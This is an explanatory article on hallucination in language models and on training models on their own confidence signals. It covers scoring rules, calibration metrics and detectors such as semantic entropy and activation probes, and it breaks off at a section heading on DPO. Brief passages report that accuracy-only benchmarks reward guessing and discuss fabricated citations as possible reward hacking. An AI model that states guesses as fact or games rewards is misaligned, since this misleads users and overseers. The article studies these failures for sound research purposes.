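# Training language models on their own confidence to reduce hallucinations

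## Why models guess, and how a fall in guessing is measured

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to assign a probability to each possible next word. It writes by drawing on those probabilities one word at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their answers to factual questions are fluent but sometimes false. A hallucination, or fabrication, is a plausible but false statement of fact that a model presents as true. Developers have tried to reduce hallucinations with search engines, larger models and corrections from human raters. Another approach is to train a model on its own confidence. A model often carries some measurable signal of whether its answer is likely to be right, even when it states guesses in the same tone as things it knows. These methods turn that signal into a target for further training.

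Language models can guess even when told to answer only if they know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for the birthday of lead author Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

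The model had not learned the date, which is a minor fault because few people know it. Giving a date when the instruction called for none is a separate fault that needs a different fix. A search engine or more training data can supply a missing fact, but neither makes the model flag the facts it still lacks. The model's replies also differed from one another. A model that had learned the date would have repeated it, so anyone who asked three times could have seen that the replies were guesses, although no single reply showed this.

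### Why pretraining leaves errors behind

Kalai and his co-authors, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace hallucination to two stages of a model's development. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. They prove that errors would arise at this stage even if the training text contained no falsehoods and plenty of honest "I don't know"s. Their proof relies on an easier task.

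Take a mixture of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible falsehoods picked at random, and sort it into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting, because it gives every statement a probability. Count a statement as valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and as invalid otherwise. The two kinds of sorting mistake both cost something when the model writes. If a falsehood sits above the cut-off, the model will produce it at least that often. If true statements sit below the cut-off, a well-fitted model must still give the region below the cut-off about as much probability as the training text does, and the truths there are too few to absorb it, so the remainder lands on falsehoods. Put together:

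rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays the ratio |V|/|E| is small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the total probability those statements have in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because when δ is large, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its fit.

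Correct spellings are easy to tell from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns, and models rarely misspell words. For arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete bound. A pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that occur exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals occur many times in the data, and models seldom get them wrong. The bound uses facts seen once to estimate how many facts were never seen, a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of items that appear once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. The full bound subtracts δ and two corrections, 2/|E| and a term that shrinks as the training set grows (about half a percentage point with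 a billion examples).

The theorem concerns pretrained models with a small δ, and later training can make δ large. A system that answers only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. One-off facts also don't account for every fabrication. Books and papers are mentioned repeatedly on web pages, in CVs and in reference lists, so the bound predicts few errors about them, yet models are notorious for inventing references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, suggests that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. It adds that an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely supports the link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

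### Why tests reward a guess

Later stages of training remove some of the errors that pretraining leaves. Kalai and his co-authors argue that others persist because most tests of language models reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A random guess at someone's birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of getting a point, while "I don't know" never gets one, so guessing is the better choice however unsure the model is. Developers use these scores to choose data, methods and finished models. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a grading scale on which "I don't know" may rank below a fair answer with factual errors.

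Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, the usual headline figure, despite making far more errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports the same pattern in another run, in which o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly.

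In a second experiment, in February 2026, the same team added a simple safeguard to four frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). The model answers each question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of the questions to 14%, and its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Across the four models, the safeguard reduced errors by 10 to 32 percentage points and accuracy by 3 to 13 points. A developer who reports accuracy alone would have to reject the safeguard because it lowers that score.

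This establishes that scoring by accuracy penalizes caution, but not how much the tests contribute to today's hallucinations. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly objects that Kalai and his co-authors name both a missing fact and a bad incentive as causes without separating them empirically. It tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model can retrieve about as little in either case, but what counts as an honest reply differs.

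### A score under which silence can win

The remedy that Kalai and his co-authors propose is a penalty for errors, set by a confidence threshold t that the question states openly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right can then expect, from answering,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). A model that is 80% likely to be right expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should abstain. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9, while t = 0 removes the penalty and leaves ordinary accuracy.

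Exams have long penalised wrong answers; the American SAT once did, and some Indian entrance exams have too. The proposal adds the step of telling the model the rule. No single penalty suits every use, since an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented load limit for a lift, so a model that isn't told the threshold has no single best way to behave. A model that is told the threshold, t, should answer when its chance of being right exceeds t and abstain otherwise, whatever the value of t. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. They acknowledge that it has a practical weakness, because real users seldom state a threshold.

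When the scoring rules were stated, the two-answer safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero, where a variant of it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Making the rule explicit therefore removes the incentive problem. Without the safeguard, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had declined every question. Stating the stakes in the prompt did not make these models cautious enough, which leaves room for training to help.

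### What training on confidence can change

Training a model on its own confidence does not give it new facts. If Kalai's birthday was missing from DeepSeek-V3's training text, rewarding confident answers will not supply it. The training may, however, make the model's claims better match what it can reliably get right.

The SimpleQA runs give some evidence that models already have a confidence signal that training could build on. When GPT-5-mini was free to decline questions, it got about 44% of the ones it answered right. When the prompt told it always to make its best guess, it answered nearly all of the questions it had been declining. Right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and wrong ones by 55.9, so roughly one in eleven of the additional answers was right. The figures come from separate runs, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap is wide enough to indicate that the model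 had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

A model can bring what it says closer to what it knows in three ways. It can make fewer false claims, for instance by leaving a doubtful date out of a biography. It can decline to answer the question at all. Or it can answer, state its confidence, such as "about 60% sure", and let the reader decide whether to rely on the answer. Training a model to do one of these will not necessarily improve the others, and a test for one may miss the others.

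The obvious alternative is to teach the model the missing facts, but this can make hallucination worse. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information lowered hallucination at first and raised it later. Methods that rely on confidence also have a limitation. If the training text repeats a misconception often enough, the model may state it with high confidence, and these methods cannot detect the error.

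### The training methods in brief

Supervised fine-tuning continues training an existing model on questions paired with target answers. It adjusts the model's parameters to make each word of the target more probable, given the question and the words before it, by minimising the sum of −log p over the words of the target. The model learns to imitate whatever answers the targets contain. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) used the model's own earlier answer as the target for some questions and the sentence "I don't know the answer" for others.

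In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own answers instead of copying a target. It writes several answers, and a scoring rule gives each one a number, called the reward. Training then makes high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. The reward can come from an answer key, from a second model that predicts what human raters would prefer, or from a confidence signal. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a reward which favours length and confidence over accuracy steers a model towards detailed fabrication. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead gives credit for "I don't know", and the size of that credit sets the balance between right answers and errors.

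Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, each pair labeled to show which answer is better. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. Standard DPO needs no separate reward model, and the pairs can be prepared before training begins. The labels may come from people, an answer key, or the model's own confidence. Labeling by confidence doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

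Reinforcement learning of this kind usually includes a KL penalty, which limits how far the trained model moves from the starting model. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To estimate it, developers sample answers from the trained model, divide the trained model's probability for each answer by the starting model's, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. Developers multiply it by a weight, usually written β, and subtract the result from the reward, so a change in behaviour is worthwhile only if it adds more to the reward than to the penalty. If β is too small, the model can start producing strange text that happens to score well, and if β is too large, the model hardly changes. DPO has the same restraint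 built into its formula.

### Counting errors without rewarding silence

Making a model decline every question would eliminate its errors, but also its correct answers. A lower error rate therefore means little unless we also know how the number of correct answers changed.

Papers calculate "hallucination rate" from different counts and different totals, so the term alone doesn't show what was measured. Kalai and colleagues use it for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives GPT-5-mini 20.8% on SimpleQA. The same errors make up 57% of the questions it answered. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses the term for answering when the model should have abstained. In one of its tests, the model receives 100 questions without supporting text and only abstention counts as correct, so a true answer from memory would count as a hallucination.

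Accuracy on answered questions is the number of right answers divided by the number of answers given, with abstentions left out. It rises when a model learns to drop its bad guesses, but it can stay the same when a model drops nearly all its answers. Tjandra and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers all 2,500 questions of a test at 70% accuracy and a retrained version that answers only ten of them, also at 70%. The retrained version scores as well as the original even though it is close to useless.

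Their own measure, the accuracy-engagement distance (AED), takes both into account. Let D be the number of questions, C the number the model answers correctly and I the number it answers incorrectly. A perfect model has I = 0 and C = D. AED is the distance from that ideal point, scaled so that the worst case comes to 1:

AED = sqrt((I² + (D − C)²) / (2D²))

A lower AED is better, as the formula shows, although one sentence in the paper reverses the scale. The model that answers everything has C = 1,750 and I = 750, so both I and D − C equal 750 and its AED is 750/2,500 = 0.30. The version that answers ten questions has C = 7 and I = 3, and its AED is 0.71. A model that always abstains has C = 0 and I = 0, so its AED is the square root of one half, also 0.71. A model that answers every question wrongly has an AED of 1.

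AED implicitly weighs errors against abstentions. If a model makes one more guess, with probability p of being right, the guess is expected to improve AED when p exceeds about I/(I + D − C). This threshold is never more than one half, because D − C counts both wrong answers and abstentions, and it falls towards zero when the model has made few errors so far. Some guesses therefore improve AED even though a penalty of 3 for wrong answers would discourage them, and a model tuned for a low AED may still guess far too often for medicine or law.

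The SimpleQA figures show how much the choice of measure can matter. In the table below, the first column of results comes from Kalai and colleagues, and the others are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, answered questions | Score per question, penalty 1 | Score per question, penalty 3 | AED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 21.1% | −0.56 | −2.10 | 0.78 |
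| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 43.5% | −0.05 | −0.46 | 0.61 |
| A model that always abstains | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

Only accuracy over all questions puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini. The remaining measures agree on the order of those two and disagree about silence: AED rates GPT-5-mini above a model that never answers, and the penalty scores rate it below. (Neither model had seen a penalty in its instructions, so the penalty columns describe how the answers would have fared and say nothing about whether the models could have adjusted.)

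Long answers need to be split into separate claims, with the correct and incorrect ones counted. A biography may contain thirty claims, and marking the whole text wrong because of one bad date discards most of the information. Suppose training takes a model from 20 correct and 5 incorrect claims per biography to 8 correct and 1 incorrect. The share of correct claims rises from 80% to 89%, but the reader loses twelve true claims along with four false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use, and readers can't judge it if a paper reports only the percentage.

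### Measuring confidence itself

A model's numerical confidence, whether the model states it or a researcher extracts it, needs to be tested separately from its answers. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that 70% of the claims given 70% confidence are true. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), five models forecast the outcomes of events from Kalshi, a prediction market. They were overconfident, with average confidence between 74% and 82% but accuracy between 65% and 69%. Training can create such gaps. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

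The usual summary figure is expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width. If a model gets 45 of 60 answers right (75%) at 90% confidence, and 20 of 40 right at 50% confidence, the first bin is off by 15 percentage points and the second by zero, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

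A model can have low calibration error however much it hallucinates. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. The same stated confidence from a model that is always right would give the largest possible calibration error. Perfect calibration can also be useless in practice. If a model is right on 70% of questions and states 70% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to withhold.

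AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5, which is also the score of the model that always states 70%. The model with 60 answers at 90% and 40 at 50% gets 0.63. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that gave 90% to all its right answers and 80% to all its wrong ones would get a perfect 1 despite being badly calibrated.

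*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, to show why weak separation matters in practice. The confidence scores tend to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones, but the two groups overlap a good deal. A statistical correction makes the scores almost perfectly calibrated without removing the overlap. The distributions used give an AUROC of roughly 0.7, and a cut-off strict enough to reduce wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions would also withhold more than half of the right ones. AUROC is therefore more informative than calibration for abstention, though a reader who wants to act on a stated "60%" depends on calibration.

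All of these measures depend on telling right answers from wrong ones. Multiple-choice questions can be graded with an answer key, but free-text answers are usually graded by another language model. GPT-4.1 graded the SimpleQA answers above by comparing them with short reference answers. Long answers are harder to grade because the grader must pick out the claims and check each one. Kalai and colleagues note that model graders make mistakes even in mathematics and sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists model graders among the things that can make fabrication worse. Using the same grader before and after training cancels some of the grading error, but only if the grader errs equally often on both sets of answers. Training can make a model's answers shorter or more hesitant, and the grader may respond to those changes, so part of a measured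 gain or loss can come from the grader.

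## How a model's confidence is read

Calibration error and AUROC are both calculated from a confidence score. To get that score, researchers can use the probabilities a model computes as it writes, compare its answers to the same question asked repeatedly, ask it about its own answer, or examine its internal activations. These methods differ in how much computation they need, which errors they catch, and whether building them requires known correct answers.

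Suppose a user asks a model ten times what year a certain bridge opened. The model answers "1955" six times, "1953" three times and "1950" once.

### Token probabilities

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

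log p(answer) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + …

Each probability is conditional on the question and the tokens already written. Suppose the model replies with only the year, each year is a single token, and the three years have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The answer "1955" then has a log-probability of ln 0.6, or about −0.51.

Token entropy also takes the alternatives into account. At each position it is

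H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v that the model could write next. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. For the bridge it is 0.90 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HaluNet*, combine the two quantities because log-probability measures confidence in the token the model wrote, while entropy measures how many other continuations were plausible. Neither requires correct answers, and both come from calculations the model performs anyway.

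These scores are harder to interpret for full sentences. A long answer has a lower probability than a short one simply because more token probabilities are multiplied together. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens, which is called length normalisation, corrects for this but can hide uncertainty about one part of the answer. If the model writes a 20-token sentence and is sure of everything except the year, which has a probability of 60% (a log-probability of −0.51), the average is −0.51/20, or about −0.026, which corresponds to 97% per token. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use length normalisation in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* because it has had some success in practice, but they acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification.

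Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Even when a model strongly favors one year, it may split probability between "The bridge opened in 1955" and "It opened in 1955", which lowers the probability of both sentences. A false sentence can also be highly probable. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) attributes this to pretraining, which teaches a model to produce fluent continuations rather than calibrated estimates of truth.

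### Agreement among repeated answers

Repeated sampling avoids the problem of wording by comparing what the answers mean. Researchers put answers with the same meaning into one group and calculate each group's share of the samples. For the bridge the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and three different figures can summarise them:

- Maximum confidence is the largest share, 0.6.
- Expected confidence is the sum of the squared shares, 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. It equals the probability that two answers drawn independently from these shares agree.
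- Semantic entropy is −Σ share × log(share), about 0.90 nats. It runs the other way, from 0 when all ten answers agree to 2.30 when all ten differ.

Maximum confidence does not depend on how the minority answers are distributed. If the four minority answers had been four different years, maximum confidence would still be 0.6, but expected confidence would fall to 0.40 and semantic entropy would rise to 1.23.

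Farquhar and colleagues group two answers together if each entails the other in the context of the question, as "1955" and "The bridge opened in 1955" do. The algorithm takes the answers one at a time, compares each with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if it finds no match. The team chose GPT-3.5 to judge entailment because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. Without grouping, ten differently worded sentences would have the maximum entropy of 2.30 even if they all gave the same year. Tjandra and colleagues make this objection to R-Tuning-U, an earlier method that computes entropy over exact strings.

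Grouping can also separate answers that belong together. "3 May 1955" entails "1955", but "1955" does not entail "3 May 1955". If two of the six matching answers included the day, the shares would become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and semantic entropy would rise to 1.28, although the model is no less sure of the year. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case in which a model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. Their method wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation, their term for a false answer that changes arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

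The bridge calculation only counts answers. When token probabilities are available, the standard version of semantic entropy instead adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. The two versions performed about equally well in tests by Farquhar and colleagues, so counting is a good option for models that return only text.

Any such score depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how closely sampling follows the model's probabilities. At temperature 1 it follows them exactly. At 0.5 the probabilities are squared and rescaled, which in the single-token case changes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the same model appears more confident. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. A model with an 80% chance of saying "1955" each time will say it in all ten samples in about 11% of cases, and its measured entropy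 will be zero.

Long texts need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model generated questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's uncertainty score was the average semantic entropy over those questions.

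Sampling needs no correct answers, but it takes a lot of computation. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, put it at 5 to 10 times the computation of an ordinary answer. Tong and colleagues timed 100 answers from Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, at about 105 seconds with token entropy and 773 seconds with semantic entropy.

### Asking the model about its own answer

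Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried a more direct approach on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. After a model answers a question, the researchers show it the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability it gives to "True", which they call P(True). For the bridge, P(True) might be 0.8 even though the model gives "1955" only 60% of the time, since judging an answer is a different task from producing one.

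The models tended to rate their own answers as too plausible. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped, although it mostly improved calibration and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model several of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped. For example, the prompt would include "1953" and "1950" when asking the model to judge "1955". Kadavath and colleagues also point out that a model in this set-up cannot distinguish text it wrote from text supplied by someone else. P(True) therefore measures the model's assessment of a claim, without any special access to how it arrived at the claim.

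Basic P(True) doesn't require known correct answers, but the version with worked examples does. Farquhar and colleagues, for instance, put up to 20 graded answers in the prompt.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is an estimate the model makes before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the model and trained it to predict the share of sampled answers that would be correct. For the ten sampled answers about the bridge, that share is 0.6 if the bridge opened in 1955, 0.3 if it opened in 1953, and zero if it opened in 1957. The samples are the same in all three cases, so computing the training target requires an answer key.

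After training, P(IK) rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a useful hint for a maths problem. A high score might still mean only that a question is easy for any model. One experiment partly tested this with two models of similar ability but different pretraining data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, and training a model on its own record of successes and failures, instead of the other's, helped slightly. The score therefore depends partly on the particular model, though perhaps not by much.

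### Confidence in words or numbers

A user can also ask for a confidence level and get a reply such as "1955, about 90% sure". This works with any chatbot, uses a few extra tokens and doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In an early attempt to train for this, mentioned by Kadavath and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2022) taught models to express calibrated confidence in words on arithmetic problems.

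A model generates its stated confidence as text like any other, and nothing in that process makes it agree with the model's other signals. In the example, the model's stated confidence is 90%, but it gives "1955" in only 60% of samples. Faithful calibration means that these two figures agree, whether or not 1955 is right. A model can therefore be faithfully calibrated but poorly calibrated in the ordinary sense, or the reverse.

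In a related test, Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each claim extracted from the biographies it had written was likely to be true. This self-check separated true claims from false ones less well than semantic entropy did. The result covers 150 claims from a single older model.

### Probes on activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, known as activations or a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that estimates some property from those numbers. Many probes use logistic regression:

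P(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w a list of learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into a probability. To find the weights, researchers collect the model's answers to many questions, grade them against an answer key and fit the probe to the grades. In the example, the probe would take the hidden state at the end of "1955", and someone would need to know when the bridge opened to grade that answer for training.

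*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to Azaria and Mitchell (2023), whose classifiers predicted the truth of statements better than the probability of the text did. It also cites Cencerrado and others (2025), who use activations on the question alone to predict whether the answer will be correct, so such a probe could stop a model before it writes anything.

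Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy, which removed the need for an answer key. They sampled ten answers to each training question and calculated the entropy. They then split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups, choosing the cut-off that minimised the squared distances from each group's average, and trained a logistic regression to predict the group from a single hidden state. Sampling is needed only during training, so afterwards the probe adds almost no computation to producing an answer.

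These probes predicted the high or low label with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95. They did slightly worse when they used the hidden state just before the answer began. To check whether the probe followed the model's actual uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B passages containing the answers to trivia questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, even though it was trained without passages.

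Semantic entropy probes predicted errors about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions resembled the training questions, and 2 to 10 AUROC points better on unfamiliar tasks. Full sampling was still more accurate. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to predict than correctness because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on outside facts.

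More recent designs use more of the model's computation. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, measure how much each token's hidden state varies from layer to layer and train a small network on the whole sequence. In one false sentence that placed the city of Praia in Portugal, this variation spiked at the word "Portugal". A probe that used only the last token or an average could have missed this spike. Van Dijk's method uses attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, and measures how far each set of weights is from uniform. Tong and colleagues combine hidden states with token log-probability and entropy. All three methods need correctness labels. To produce theirs, Tong and colleagues have the answering model compare its answer with a reference answer in three rounds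 and take the majority vote. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.874 against human judgements of 300 answers.

### How well the signals separate right answers from wrong ones

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy clearly outperformed other measures in tests of six open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five question datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy over whole answers and 0.687 for a probe. However, the probe used only the model's final hidden state and 400 training examples from each dataset. Tong and colleagues later trained on about 12,300 answers for one dataset and 130,000 for another.

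Trained detectors have since outperformed sampling in several comparisons. The table gives AUROCs that Srey and colleagues measured on Llama 3.2 3B. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, MATH of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Perplexity is a form of length-normalised probability, and SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's classifier.

| Signal | Needs correct answers to build | TriviaQA | MATH | MMLU |
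|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | No, in its basic form | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Perplexity | No | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Token entropy | No | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Hidden-state probe (SAPLMA) | Yes | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Layer-variation detector (Srey and colleagues) | Yes | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

Semantic entropy did better than the older probe on trivia and worse on mathematics. On MMLU, every signal was close to chance. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the layer-variation detector reached 0.64 on that benchmark, while semantic entropy stayed at 0.51. The MMLU results contrast with those of Kadavath and colleagues, whose largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The two results may not conflict, because their largest model was several times bigger and the prompt format made a large difference in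 their tests.

Giving the model a supporting passage can also change the ranking. When Tong and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the relevant passages, token entropy beat semantic entropy on the reading-comprehension set SQuAD (0.73 against 0.62), and the two were nearly level on TriviaQA (0.72 and 0.74). Their own detector scored 0.84 on SQuAD and 0.89 on TriviaQA. One possible reason the ranking changes is that a model given a passage tends to misread it the same way each time, so its sampled answers show little disagreement.

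On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, van Dijk reports 0.78 for attention with Mistral 7B, against 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.55 for perplexity. The comparison scores come from another paper, so part of the gap may come from differences in set-up. In each of these newer comparisons, the best-scoring method is the one the paper introduced. Most of the tests use open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. Probes need access to a model's activations, which Farquhar and colleagues did not have for GPT-4.

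### Errors the model repeats every time

Now suppose the model answers "1953" all ten times, although the bridge opened in 1955. Maximum and expected confidence are both 1, and semantic entropy is 0. The model would have received the same scores if it had answered "1955" ten times. A score based only on the sizes of the groups cannot distinguish these cases, and taking more samples doesn't help. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not detect such errors. In a press release from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said that the most dangerous failures come when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic".

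Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often a model repeats the same wrong answer. They took a model's most probable answer and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Across nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' mistakes. The low temperature probably raises the count, since it makes a model repeat its most probable answer more often.

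To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and dataset. Both contained correct answers. One added errors that varied, and the other added the same number of self-consistent errors. The ranges below cover two datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each probe was trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Signal | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
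|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy scored below 0.5 in six of the eight tests, meaning that it tended to indicate more certainty for errors than for correct answers. This is probably because the errors were, by definition, the same in every sample, whereas some of the correct answers varied. Token probability does little better, since a model that always gives the same answer usually assigns it a high probability. P(True) remains somewhat useful, perhaps because a model can sometimes reject a statement that it would still produce.

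The probe results suggest that activations contain information about these errors. Comparing only unanimous answers is a stricter test, because a probe can't rely on differences in consistency. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) does this for questions about company finances, keeping only answers that a model repeated in all eight samples. On the FinQA dataset, a probe that used activations from before the answer began had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73 across three models, better than signals based on the output. On another dataset, TAT-QA, there were only 44 to 74 unanimous wrong answers per model, too few to establish an advantage. An AUROC of about 0.7 also matches the weak separation in the simulation described earlier, so abstaining based on this signal would withhold many right answers.

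These probes learned from graded answers. A semantic entropy probe trains without an answer key and would probably do worse, because its training labels put errors that the model repeats consistently in the same low-entropy group as well-known facts. Farquhar and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question as a possible extension of sampling, which might expose errors that depend on a particular wording. Rephrasing would not expose a misconception that the model repeats under every wording.

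It is also unclear how much probes that catch these errors detect the model's own doubt. Tan and colleagues fed answers from Qwen2.5 7B to other models and trained probes on those models' activations. On self-consistent errors about science, a probe on Qwen2.5 7B's own activations scored 0.825, while probes on two 3-billion-parameter models scored about 0.813. If a smaller model's activations are nearly as informative, much of the signal may reflect how hard the question is or how suspicious the answer looks, and little of it may be specific to the model that answered.

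A second model can also contribute knowledge that the first one lacks. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore took a weighted average of probe scores from the answering model and a verifier, which raised in-domain AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. This average reflects less of the answering model's own confidence as the verifier gets larger. When Qwen2.5 72B checked Qwen2.5 7B's science answers, the weighting that worked best on the validation data gave no weight to the smaller model's activations.

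## Training the model to prefer its more confident drafts

A model that writes two biographies of the same person will usually get more facts right in one than in the other. If a confidence score can be used to identify the better draft, DPO can train the model to write more like it without anyone checking facts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for paragraph-length texts, partly because of the cost of human fact-checking. The paper cites earlier research in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000.

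### From a draft to a score

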